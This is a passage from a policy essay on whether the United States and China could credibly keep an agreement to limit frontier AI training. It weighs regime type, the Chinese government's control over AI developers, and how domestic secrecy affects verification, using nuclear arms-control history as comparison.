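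Investment treaties, in which governments promise not to seize or mistreat the property of foreign firms, give another rough measure. Across about 170 countries, democracies were slightly more likely than autocracies to face at least one claim in a given year. The difference was 2.9 percentage points in the simplest comparison and 1.4 points after allowing for income, growth, trade and the number of treaties signed. The average country faced a claim in about 3 years out of 100. A claim is only an accusation, and firms may be more willing to bring one against a government they don't fear. Still, if autocracies were by nature more likely to break their word, one would expect them to face more claims than democracies.

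Under a treaty of this kind, a foreign tribunal can also order a government to pay substantial compensation quickly. This can make an autocrat's promise believable even when his own courts can't. No foreign tribunal could do the same for a promise to limit AI training, but the other government's ability to resume training would have a similar effect.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim about character. Governments that jail their critics have quite different compliance records, and the differences seem to depend on how they share power at the top. But the findings come from money, trade and treaties in general, where the temptation to cheat is usually much smaller than it would be for a technology that might decide who dominates the century.

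Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev describe a more direct test, now under way, in *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*. Their experiment is designed for 2,000 senior officials in ten countries, some democratic and some autocratic. Each official sees hypothetical treaties that vary in subject, underlying values, enforcement and other states' compliance. The researchers expect officials in democracies to favour compliance more than officials in autocracies, especially when a treaty calls for social and political reform. They expect the gap to narrow when a treaty is mainly technical and respects states' autonomy. They appear not to have published results yet.

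If their expectation is right, the wording of an AI agreement will matter a good deal. Chinese officials could regard a cap on training runs as a technical rule, but they would be much less likely to see a clause on surveillance that way. However, the experiment measures officials' preferences, and in China a few leaders, who are unlikely to be among the respondents, would decide whether to break a major security agreement.

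### What the exception implies for Xi

The evidence against repressive governments is strongest for personalist regimes, so it matters whether China under Xi counts as one. The threat data end in 1999, long before he took power, so they can't settle the question.

Barbara Geddes, whose classification of dictatorships much of this research uses, identifies a personalist regime by whether the leader personally controls the security apparatus and whether high office depends on his favour. She identifies a single-party regime by whether the party influences policy, controls most political careers and has working local branches. China today seems to meet both descriptions. The Communist Party still controls careers from the village upward, but the legislature abolished the two-term limit on Xi's presidency in 2018, he began a third term as party leader in 2022, and the men around him largely owe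 him their positions. The analysis of threats grouped such mixed cases with the personalist regimes, and Chyzh's "bossism" comes close to describing them.

It is therefore reasonable to treat China as at least partly within the exception. China has probably changed too much for older findings about single-party states to show that its commitments are as credible as a democracy's.

How much this should worry a partner depends on how much of the deterrence came from punishment at home. Suppose that L, the loss to a cheat who is caught, was 10, and that 2 of those points came from the leader's colleagues, who can no longer punish him. L falls to 8. If p, the chance of being caught in time, is 0.4, the expected loss is 3.2, slightly more than a gain of 3 from cheating. If p is 0.35, the expected loss is 2.8, and the leader is better off cheating. A partner could make up for the missing punishment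 with slightly better monitoring, provided that most of L came from foreign retaliation to begin with.

Chyzh also reports that governments of every type were more likely to sign an agreement with a boss, and less likely to comply with it. If this also holds for AI agreements, Americans who expect Xi to cheat may cheat first, and Chinese officials would have to allow for that when deciding how far to trust the United States.

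Domestic uses of AI could also strengthen personalist rule, mainly through surveillance of senior officials, which outsiders seldom discuss. Street cameras in Shanghai do little to prevent members of the Politburo, the party's top leadership, from plotting against Xi, but a system that read their messages and mapped their meetings would make plotting far more dangerous. It would protect Xi from his colleagues, as the secret police protected Stalin but failed to protect Khrushchev. This is an inference from the research on audience costs, and nobody has shown that AI has had this effect in China. If this is right, a foreign government judging Xi's promises should pay more attention to whether he can monitor his colleagues than to how many citizens he monitors.

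### Whether repression at home leads to aggression abroad

Supporters of the argument from character could cite evidence from military conflict instead of treaties. Mary Caprioli and Peter Trumbore found that from 1980 to 2001, states with bad human rights records were more likely to become involved in violent disputes with other states. This is probably the best statistical evidence that states' conduct at home is linked to their conduct abroad.

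Other studies suggest the connection is less direct. *Credible Autocracies*, a dissertation from the University of California, Los Angeles, found that party-dominated regimes fought each other about as often as democracies did. Such regimes are often very repressive, so repression alone can't explain who fights. Mazumder (2017), in *Autocracies and the International Sources of Cooperation*, found that autocracies were less likely to start militarised disputes as they became more central to the network of preferential trade agreements. On this evidence, China should be more cautious than an isolated dictatorship, because it trades with nearly everyone. However, a state already planning to behave peacefully may also find it easier to sign trade deals.

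Repression could also impair a ruler's judgement. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* offers a model in which repression reduces the immediate threat to a dictator but raises the stakes of losing power later. He therefore chooses subordinates for loyalty over competence, and they are less likely to prevent a mistake. In this model, the ruler is rational but makes terrible decisions because he is badly informed.

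This matters for AI because the compliance condition assumes that a government can estimate p and L. A ruler may break an agreement that was in his interest to keep if his intelligence chief tells him that the Americans will never notice or will be too divided to respond. A partner can reduce this danger by making its monitoring visible and stating its response in advance, so that the ruler doesn't rely on a nervous subordinate for this information, though he may still not believe it.

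### Promises about a state's own people

The most obvious evidence that repressive governments break their word comes from human rights treaties. *Do Human Rights Agreements Prolong the Tenure of Autocratic Ratifiers?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff, 2012) examines how autocracies behaved before and after joining several such treaties, including the United Nations Convention against Torture.

A study using data from 113 countries compared levels of torture under autocrats who would later ratify a treaty and those who wouldn't, controlling for income, growth, trade and opposition parties. The future ratifiers tortured more. Earlier work by the same researchers found that autocracies that went on to sign the torture convention were roughly 15 per cent more likely to receive the worst score, for frequent torture. Idriss Déby of Chad, for example, faced repeated coup attempts between 1990 and 1995,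 often responded with large-scale torture, and then signed the convention in 1995.

Signing did little to reduce abuse. Hollyer and Rosendorff found at best a weak fall in torture among autocracies that signed, compared with those that did not. Daniel Hill matched ratifiers with similar countries that had not ratified and found that ratifying was associated with worse abuse. Other results are less bleak. Simmons found small improvements in countries moving towards democracy, and some researchers have found no difference between the earlier records of countries that joined and those that did not.

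Rulers who torture may sign human rights treaties because doing so helps them stay in power. Hollyer and Rosendorff found that autocrats who had ratified half of 20 human rights instruments had about a 9% chance of losing office in their fifth year, compared with 15% for those who had ratified none. They suggest that signing makes exile riskier for a ruler, because other countries could prosecute him once he falls, so his opponents conclude that he will fight to the end, and some give up. But Hollyer and Rosendorff can't rule out that the toughest rulers both sign more treaties and last longer, in which case the treaties don't help them stay in power.

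The finding gives anyone negotiating with such a government reason to worry that it may be signing for an audience at home. But the poor record of these treaties is much weaker evidence about compliance with a security agreement. A government that tortures its prisoners harms people under its own rule. Another state gains nothing by torturing prisoners in reply, and Hollyer and Rosendorff note that states rarely punish each other for such violations. L is therefore close to zero, and even certain detection would not deter a government from torture.

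If China broke a training limit, the United States would itself be harmed and could respond by resuming training. The prospect of that response could give even a ruler who ignores the torture convention a reason to keep the training limit. He might still break it, because the gain from cheating could also be much larger than from violating the torture convention.

A promise about AI itself shows the same problem. In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, which says that governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China accepted it, but Chinese police forces have since continued adding AI to the camera networks that Ryan and colleagues describe.

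Chinese officials could reply that looking for crimes with cameras isn't mass surveillance, and that the recommendation isn't legally binding. Most of the democracies that Feldstein found using AI surveillance in 2019 also belonged to UNESCO. Even so, the episode suggests that the Chinese government will endorse a principle on AI without much intention of applying it, at least when the principle protects Chinese citizens and no one will check.

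Like the UNESCO recommendation, the November 2026 statement on keeping humans involved in military decisions has no obvious means of verification. But each military has its own reason to fear a machine starting a war by mistake, and either could do the same if it learned that the other had removed its officers from the decision. The UNESCO precedent is therefore a reason to expect the statement to constrain little, but only a weak reason to expect China to violate it.

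### Elections and exits

Democracies can also abandon agreements when an election changes the government. The United States negotiated a nuclear agreement with Iran under Barack Obama and left it under Donald Trump. It left the Paris climate agreement under Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again after Trump returned to office. It has also withdrawn from the World Health Organization and the UN Human Rights Council. Argentina, Brazil, the Philippines, South Africa and the United Kingdom have left major international organisations or considered leaving.

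Audience costs did not prevent the American exits, partly because the president's supporters wanted them. A leader who campaigned against an agreement may lose more support at home by staying in it than by leaving. Elections let voters punish a leader for breaking a promise, but they also let voters choose a new leader who never made it.

Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a 36-month AI pause like the one in Gan's scenario would outlast his presidency by about a year if it began in January 2027. Chinese negotiators would have to estimate whether the next president would keep it, probably before they knew who that was. They might reasonably set q, the chance that their partner complies, lower for the third year than for the first.

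An announced withdrawal is usually less harmful than secret cheating, because the other side learns of it at once and can respond. Treaties often require notice for this reason. But a lawful American exit could still leave China at a disadvantage if China had fallen behind during the pause or had let inspections replace other ways of gathering intelligence.

Counting withdrawals would also make autocracies look more reliable than they are. According to IFES, an American organisation that supports elections abroad, autocrats often prefer to take over international organisations from within, because membership lends their actions legitimacy. A government that stays in an agreement while bending its rules may do more damage than one that leaves. An AI agreement would need to guard against both, for example with a long notice period for withdrawal and inspectors whom no single member can appoint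 or dismiss.

The two countries therefore pose different risks. The risk with the United States is mostly that a new president will openly abandon what the last one signed. In China, one leader could stay in power for many years, so policy is less likely to change with an election, but fewer people could stop him from cheating or changing his mind. Such a leader can also make a deal more easily, since he doesn't have to defend it against opponents who call him weak. The statistical record doesn't show which problem would be worse for an agreement on frontier AI.

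### When instability helps

Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval in one state can make an arms control agreement with its rivals more likely, even though steady governments would seem to make better partners.

Vaynman starts from how rare such agreements are. Her data contain about 225 since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states over the same period. Rivals who are sure the other side will cheat don't sign anything. If a new leader or a wave of unrest makes them less sure, the possible gains may justify taking a chance, but only with intensive monitoring. States that already trust each other respond to similar doubt by writing down what they had left informal, with light reporting requirements. Vaynman calls the first route "risking" and the second "hedging".

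The joining condition shows how the first route works. In the earlier example, the benefit was 9, the harm 11 and the threshold for joining 0.55. Suppose that intensive inspections would catch cheating early enough to cut the harm to 3. Leaving aside the cost of the inspections, the threshold falls to 3/12, or 0.25. A state that puts q at 0.1 still refuses. If a change of leadership on the other side raises its estimate to 0.3, it will accept the inspected agreement even though it still thinks its rival will probably cheat, but it will still refuse the uninspected one.

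In her 2014 dissertation, the basis for the book, Vaynman tested the idea on agreements between adversaries from 1816 to 2007. She measured upheaval by changes of cabinet or chief executive, and separately by demonstrations, riots and strikes. Both kinds of upheaval made an agreement more likely after she controlled for other causes. Her main case is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. At the time, American officials were arguing over how far to believe Mikhail Gorbachev, and his advisers were studying Ronald Reagan's political troubles.

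Research on trade has found the reverse. Governments were less likely to sign preferential trade agreements when domestic opinion was unstable, and those that did sign added safeguards against a later backlash. Both findings may hold, because trading partners usually start with some confidence in each other, which uncertainty can reduce, whereas military rivals may start with so little that uncertainty can only help.

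If Vaynman is right, AI used for domestic control might make arms control harder even if it doesn't make governments more likely to cheat. A government that could detect every protest before it spread and every disloyal official before he acted would have fewer riots and changes of leadership, so its rivals would have fewer occasions to reconsider a settled belief that it cheats. Vaynman does not draw this inference when setting out her theory, and nobody appears to have tested whether AI makes regimes more stable.

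There are reasons to doubt this. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how China's health codes suppressed discontent for a time and then helped produce the protests of November 2022, so automated control may make upheaval rarer but more sudden. A ruler who feels secure may also be less afraid to let in foreign inspectors. And China's use of AI in policing would not make American politics more stable, so Beijing would still have reasons to revise its opinion of Washington every few years.

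## Whether governments can make their own AI developers comply

A government that sincerely intends to keep a limit on AI training can still fail if one of its companies ignores the limit. Many people expect China to be better able to prevent this. A commentary in China-US Focus argues that the country's "institutional strength" should let it avoid the Western path of putting development first. A state that already makes its technology companies censor their users would seem well equipped to make them obey an agreement on frontier AI.

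Most of China's AI rules apply when a company offers a product or service to the public. A dangerous model could do harm before then, for example by escaping its developer's control during testing. To enforce a limit on training, the government would need ways to control what companies do internally.

### Filing and review before release

China controls its AI developers mainly through a filing system run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Companies need the CAC's clearance to offer generative AI services, and developers of large language models must also undergo security assessments, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) describes a government that dictates what goes into a model, including its training data, and checks the result before the public can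 use it. The rules therefore affect training to some extent, but mainly to keep out politically unwelcome material.

MacCarthy argues in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) that China could easily adapt this system to safety. He is probably right about public releases, because CAC could add tests for hacking or bioweapons knowledge to the ones it already requires, and Chinese regulators do restrain companies the state favours. In 2026 CAC punished two ByteDance apps, Jianying and Jimeng AI, for breaking the rules on labelling AI-generated content (Mills, *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, 2026). After three students died in March 2025 in a Xiaomi car that had been in assisted-driving mode, regulators slowed approvals for self-driving systems that carmakers were already preparing to mass-produce (The Star, *Move fast, but obey the rules*, 2026).

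Training is harder for regulators to oversee because starting a large training run does not trigger a security assessment under Chinese rules meant partly to prevent chatbot addiction. The rules require a company to carry out an assessment when it launches a service, makes a major technical change or passes 1,000,000 registered users, according to a commentary on a University of Cologne blog.

The official registers also give an incomplete picture of what companies have built. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*, they list families of models rather than versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry and updates mostly don't appear. A company could train a far more capable model under a name already on the list, and a model used only by its own staff might never need an entry.

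The system also produces little evidence that outsiders can check. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety-test results for only 31 of them, and only nine had results by launch (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). The companies may have run tests privately and shown them to CAC, but a foreign government can't assume that they did.

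### Export licences and state money

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models and computing clusters. The controls would apply to running a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to foreigners' use of it through an online connection to China, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Six days later an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Such controls could stop a dangerous model from spreading, which a frontier agreement might well require, but they wouldn't stop a company from training one.

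*The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) lists subsidies, state-backed finance and government procurement among the means by which Beijing pushes companies in one direction. Using AI for domestic control gives the government more leverage, since developers that sell to the police and courts, as Baidu and iFlyTek do, could lose those contracts. But losing a grant matters less to a company with its own money and chips, and Chinese AI companies have raised a great deal of private money. Chinese start-ups received 48 per cent of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2017, some of it from foreign investors, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

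### What happened to Manus

The Chinese state also has powers that don't depend on a product launch or a grant. Manus, founded by a Chinese team, makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. The company moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut its Chinese workforce, and in December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy it for more than $2 billion.

In March 2026 the Chinese authorities barred two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). On 27 April an office of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to undo it. By August Manus was going independent, according to Stanciuc's *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* (2026).

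Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, traces the order to investment rules that took effect in 2021. The rules let officials reverse a deal as well as prevent one, and officials look at where a company's technology, staff and data come from rather than where it is registered. The order was one line long, and The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China's block* points out that this gave the companies very little to contest.

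A founder who knows that the police can stop him at the airport will probably take an unwritten instruction seriously, including one about a training run. Officials can use this power over a company's internal work as easily as over its products, but they have to know what to forbid. The NDRC took four months to block Meta's purchase even though Meta had announced it publicly, and a company would not announce a secret training run.

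### Who would notice a forbidden training run

No Chinese agency has clear authority to judge the risks of frontier models. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who can test advanced models aren't the ones with power. CAC controls online information, the industry ministry sets technical standards and the NDRC plans data centres, while two security ministries and the army have their own interests. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of institutes and doesn't test models itself, though some of its members do. One state-affiliated think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for hacking, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The think tank has no power to keep those models off the market.

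China's guidance on AI risk has developed faster than its legal powers over developers. Version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers loss of control and misuse for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. It also gives advice for the research stage, such as keeping a way to return to an earlier version of a model, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains. The framework is not law, so a developer can disregard it without committing an offence. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that Beijing's appeals for cooperation would be more credible if it passed binding rules at least as strong as California's.

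The division of authority is partly deliberate. According to Asia Society, Xi has balanced the portfolios of senior leaders instead of putting all AI policy under one chain of command, and the agencies check one another. This may help him keep control of the elite, but it is inconvenient for a foreign government that wants to deal with a single capable regulator.

Chinese companies are also less obedient than their record on censorship suggests. The National Data Administration, created in 2023, has tried to inventory the data that companies hold and has reportedly met resistance. Officials can check whether a company has deleted a post by looking at its website, but training runs take place on private servers, which they can't check that way.

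Local governments could make compliance harder to enforce, because their leaders gain from growth and prestige. During China's 2013–2017 campaign against smog, officials in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their industries, until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Anhui's government would have a similar reason to ignore it if iFlyTek, the province's best-known AI company, broke a training limit.

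A Chinese regulator that finds a breach can act only if the Party lets it. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, Jack Ma's finance company, days before trading was due to start. They had already approved the sale, but Ma had publicly criticised financial regulation and alarmed the leadership. Few governments could have stopped so large a company so quickly. But regulators that reversed an approval to suit the leadership would probably also stay silent if it wanted a training run to continue. The head of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, so he is poorly placed to object.

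### China's nuclear regulators

China's civil nuclear industry is the best evidence that a regulator without political independence can still be reliable. The National Nuclear Safety Administration, which regulates the reactors, and the China Atomic Energy Authority are both part of ministries that the Party controls. Most accounts nevertheless describe Chinese nuclear regulation as a success. The two bodies work with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit Chinese facilities under an international agreement and take their own measurements.

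Several conditions help China enforce nuclear safety rules. The Party has its own reasons to fear a reactor accident, so the leadership and the regulator both want to prevent one. A few state-owned companies run the reactors at large, fixed sites, and inspectors can count nuclear material. China's leaders may come to fear an AI accident as much as a nuclear one, but AI developers are more numerous and mostly private, and they can copy a finished model to another building in minutes.

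As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China chooses which civil facilities to offer for IAEA inspection, and those inspections don't cover its weapons programme. The record therefore shows that a regulator under Party control can enforce a rule the Party wants enforced, but not what it would do if the leadership decided to cheat on a treaty.

### American control

The United States has a similar gap between expertise and authority. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that encourages but doesn't require developers of the most capable models to give the government up to 30 days of access before release for classified tests, mainly of hacking ability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main pool of experts on testing frontier models, has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, but can't block a release. According to Asia Society, the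 White House forced out CAISI's new head in April after four days because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations.

The US government has found a way to compel developers. The Commerce Department used export control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5. Anthropic suspended its models, and Compliance Week describes customers losing their systems overnight because of a single directive. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes Dean Ball calling the result a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime". American control over model releases now looks much like Chinese control, but neither government appears to have a routine legal power to inspect or stop a training run.

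State law covers a little more of what happens inside the company. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Mills puts the maximum penalty at $1 million, which is small for a company that spends billions on training. Congress could go further, but none of the frontier AI bills before it had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three main proposals, each of which would let the government block dangerous models.

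Courts could help or hinder the United States in keeping a promise to limit AI training. If a president agreed to a limit and imposed it by executive order, a company could sue, arguing that no statute gave him the power, and a judge might suspend the order for months. Anthropic's victory over the Defense Department in August 2026 shows that an AI company is willing to fight the government and able to win. If Congress wrote the limit into law, courts could enforce it against a company even if the president had lost interest. Wang describes American parents suing AI companies over their children's suicides, and notes that China has crushed the independent groups that might apply similar pressure.

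### What control over companies adds to a promise

A partner judging whether another country will comply has to estimate two things. Let w be the chance that the government intends to comply, and c the chance that, if it does, all its developers obey. The overall chance of compliance, q, is then

q = w × c

Suppose w is 0.6 and the country has nine leading developers, each with an independent 98 per cent chance of obeying. The chance that all nine obey, c, is 0.98⁹, or about 0.83, which makes q about 0.50. That is below the 0.55 that the partner needed in the earlier example of a training limit. If firmer control raised each company's chance of obeying to 99.5 per cent, c would rise to about 0.96 and q to 0.57, enough for the partner to join. These figures are also illustrative, but they show that a small chance of disobedience at each company can prevent an agreement when there are several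 companies.

But control over companies can never raise q above w. If the partner thinks there is only an even chance that the government means to comply, q can't exceed 0.5, even if every developer obeys fully.

The same control may also lower w by making an official breach easier to hide. Leaders who ordered a secret training run could tell CAC not to ask about it, stop the engineers from travelling and punish anyone who talked. With less risk of being caught, a government that would otherwise comply might cheat. An American president would have more trouble keeping a private company quiet, though the United States also runs classified programmes and some companies would willingly join one.

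Beijing's power over its developers should therefore be welcome to anyone worried mainly about a reckless company. Those worried mainly about Beijing itself will want inspectors who can take their own measurements, as the IAEA's do, rather than rely on a Chinese regulator's reports.

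## Secrecy at home and the chance of detecting a breach

Inspectors who can take their own measurements still need to know where to take them. In an open country, foreigners learn a good deal from newspapers, court cases and former employees who talk. A government that controls what its people say also limits what foreigners can learn from them, so censorship and surveillance may lower p, the chance that the other side catches a breach in time to respond.

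### Bohr and Sakharov on openness

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr made this argument before anyone had tested an atomic bomb. *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes parts of memoranda he wrote in 1944 and 1945, the first of them for Franklin Roosevelt. He reasoned that any state might prepare the new weapon in secret, so safety would require free access to scientific findings and international control of "every major technical enterprise, industrial as well as military". By 1950 the talks on atomic control had failed, and Bohr had come to think that countries would have to take a first step towards openness before they could agree on anything else.

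Bohr conceded that removing the barriers would mean bigger changes for countries building a new society in "temporary seclusion", by which he meant the Soviet Union. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, wrote in The New York Review of Books that Bohr understood an open world was not quite in character for the Soviet government. Bohr hoped that an early American offer might win it over. If it refused, he thought, it would appear to lack confidence in its own cause.

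Andrei Sakharov helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became a dissident. His Nobel lecture, *Peace, Progress, Human Rights* (Sakharov, 1975), called disarmament "inconceivable without an open society" in which people could publish, travel and choose which country to live in. He also wanted international inspection groups, but thought they required a more open society.

A government could meet much of Bohr's demand by opening its laboratories and factories to inspectors while still jailing its critics. Sakharov thought this would not be enough, probably because inspectors see what their hosts show them, and only people free to talk can tell them what they missed. Bohr was more hopeful about physical access, arguing that making the materials for a bomb took such large and unusual efforts that control would be quite easy once inspectors had the right to look.

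### Three inspections or seven

The Soviet government had not always opposed inspection. *Verification* (Kokeyev and Androsov, 1990) describes a Soviet draft treaty of 1928 that would have allowed it wherever there was good reason to suspect a breach. The United States opposed inspection at that time, and the State Department had told its negotiators in 1926 that the country would not tolerate inspection by foreign bodies.

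Kokeyev and Androsov, who worked for the Soviet foreign ministry, write that a natural wish to protect the country had degenerated into "spyscare and the cult of secrecy". When Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air, Moscow refused. The United States had many more nuclear weapons and could have used the pictures to aim them.

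A ban on nuclear tests raised the problem again, because an underground explosion could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The United States first wanted about 20 inspections a year, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy lowered the request to between eight and ten, and complained that Nikita Khrushchev was still offering two or three. Early in 1963 the United States lowered its request to seven, but Khrushchev did not raise his offer above three.

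If twenty visits would have covered a fifth of the unidentified tremors, there were about 100 such tremors a year. Had inspectors picked among them at random, seven visits would have given them a 7 per cent chance of reaching the site of any one secret test, and three visits a 3 per cent chance. If ten of the 100 tremors were secret tests, inspectors would have reached at least one of them about 53 per cent of the time with seven visits and 27 per cent with three. Deterrence required a 30 per cent chance in the earlier example with g at 3 and L at 10, so the four extra visits could have decided whether cheating was deterred. The number of unidentified tremors had probably fallen by 1963, which would raise the chance of detection under both quotas. But a single informant who knew where the test had taken place would have helped inspectors more than any of the extra visits.

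Neither number came from seismology. Daley (2026) applies the dispute to AI in *Proving the Negative* and argues that each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

Khrushchev told the British ambassador that inspection was a scheme for getting spies into his country. In his memoirs, quoted by Burr and Montford, he gave another reason, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". The Americans had added to his suspicion, since Eisenhower's government valued inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Kennedy offered precautions to keep inspectors from spying on their way to a site and promised to keep the treaty separate from other intelligence gathering. He admitted that he didn't fully understand why the issue was so difficult for Khrushchev.

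The treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect without entering the other's territory, but it did not ban underground tests. Soviet secrecy therefore narrowed the agreement but did not prevent it. Khrushchev's explanation suggests that a state can refuse inspectors without planning to cheat. China might refuse them today for a similar reason if it had fewer working advanced chips than foreigners believe.

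### Inspectors arrive before the dissidents go free

In September 1986 the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection, along with the 34 other states in the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE). The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) allowed any member to demand an inspection if it suspected another of breaking the rules on large military exercises. The host had to agree within 24 hours and let the inspectors in within 36, even if it disputed the reasons for the request. It could still keep them out of restricted military sites, and it did not have to accept more than three inspections a year, the same number Khrushchev had offered for nuclear tests.

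The American negotiator, Robert Barry, told Congress a few days later that the Soviet Union had never before agreed with the West to allow inspection of military activities on its own territory (Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, *Stockholm Meeting of the Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures and Disarmament*, 1986). Moscow had accepted inspectors, but the chairman, Senator Alfonse D'Amato, pointed out that 41 people who had monitored Soviet human rights promises were still in prison and that Sakharov, who thought that openness had to come first, was still in banishment.

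This counts against Sakharov's claim if he meant that inspection is impossible in a closed society. But large troop exercises are hard to hide, and inspectors can count tanks without much help from local people.

Hotta (2021), in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference*, finds that Mikhail Gorbachev, his foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze and the diplomat at the talks overcame opposition to the change from the KGB and the military. Hotta does not consider the Chernobyl accident that April decisive. Kokeyev and Androsov add that secrecy had made sense while the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons, but became outdated once the Soviet Union had caught up around 1970. They worked for the foreign ministry, which had won the argument, so they had reason to present its policy as overdue. Because Gorbachev went on to loosen controls at home as well, the episode can't show what a government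 determined to stay closed would accept.

Lundin notes that military establishments in several countries, "not only in Moscow", fought the Stockholm provision on inspection.

### What people could reveal about an AI programme

Training an AI model causes no tremor as an underground nuclear test does, but an engineer at the company may know what a training run was for, whether managers left it out of a declaration, or whether a model did something alarming in testing. The engineer might tell the public, a colleague at another company, inspectors or a foreign intelligence service. Surveillance, censorship and secrecy law affect each of these routes differently.

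California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI companies who report catastrophic risks, but a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about such a risk could face prosecution. China's Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, covers illegally giving foreign organisations documents and data that bear on "national security and interests", even if they are not classified. An engineer could not know in advance whether the law covered a training log, and that uncertainty alone is probably enough to keep most people quiet.

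The case of Lao Dongyan suggests how little a person has to reveal before the authorities react. Lao, a well-known law professor at Tsinghua University, criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway in 2019. More recently she warned that big-data surveillance and a proposed national cyber ID would greatly expand the state's control over people's lives. Wang recounts that the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account, and that state media attacked her. She had disclosed no secrets and was commenting on policies that anyone could read about. An engineer who revealed a real secret would expect much worse.

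Wang also notes that people in China can complain about AI scams and job losses, especially when they frame their complaints as calls for responsible governance. Censors might allow a warning framed that way about one company's dangerous model, but they would almost certainly block a report that the government was breaking a treaty.

Journalists can learn what no single source knows by combining facts such as a power contract, a resignation and an unexplained order for chips. China has few reporters free to do this, which leaves the Chinese government as well as foreigners less informed. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new disease. If local officials silenced an engineer in the same way after an AI accident, Beijing might not learn of the accident and so could not report it through the incident channel. Foreign researchers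 still learn from documents that China publishes for its own purposes, as Ryan and colleagues did from police tenders, but the government can stop publishing them.

Research papers can reveal a laboratory's methods, its staff and sometimes its computing power. DeepSeek's report on its V3 model, for example, gave the number of chip-hours used in training. A halt in publication can also be informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. He could infer this because American physicists had previously published so much. If Chinese AI companies stopped describing their best models, foreigners would notice, but they couldn't tell whether the companies were hiding a breach or protecting commercial secrets.

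Silicon Valley companies learn a lot from people they hire from rivals. Chinese engineers change jobs too, but the government can keep what they know inside the country by stopping them from leaving, as it did with two founders of Manus. Under the state secrets law, revised in 2024, people in classified posts need permission to travel abroad and remain under restrictions for a time after they leave the job. Most AI engineers don't hold such posts, but a company that took secret contracts from the police or the army would bring more of its staff under these rules. This is one direct way domestic control could make a frontier agreement harder to check.

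Inspectors could interview several engineers separately and compare their answers. Harack and colleagues list access to personnel as a component of verification, alongside hardware and cryptography. But an employee who expects the police to learn what he said will repeat what his manager told him to say. Chinese security officers have already acted against commercial interviews with industry experts. In May 2023, state television showed them raiding Capvision, a Shanghai company that arranged paid conversations between Chinese experts and its clients, some of them foreign.

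Spies are the remaining way to detect a breach. American newspapers reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned more than a dozen CIA sources between 2010 and 2012, well before its police had language models. Facial recognition cameras and software that links phones to places make it even harder for a foreign intelligence officer to meet anyone unobserved.

AI surveillance is probably better at protecting a secret project than at finding dissidents. The many false alarms that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe come from scanning a whole population, whereas a laboratory might have only 500 employees. If one of them were thinking of talking to foreigners, a system that is right 99 per cent of the time would very likely flag that person along with about five innocent colleagues, and a security officer could question all six in a day. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has shown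 that a system can recognise a would-be informant that accurately, but even a much less accurate one would be useful at this scale.

### How much satellites and inspections make good

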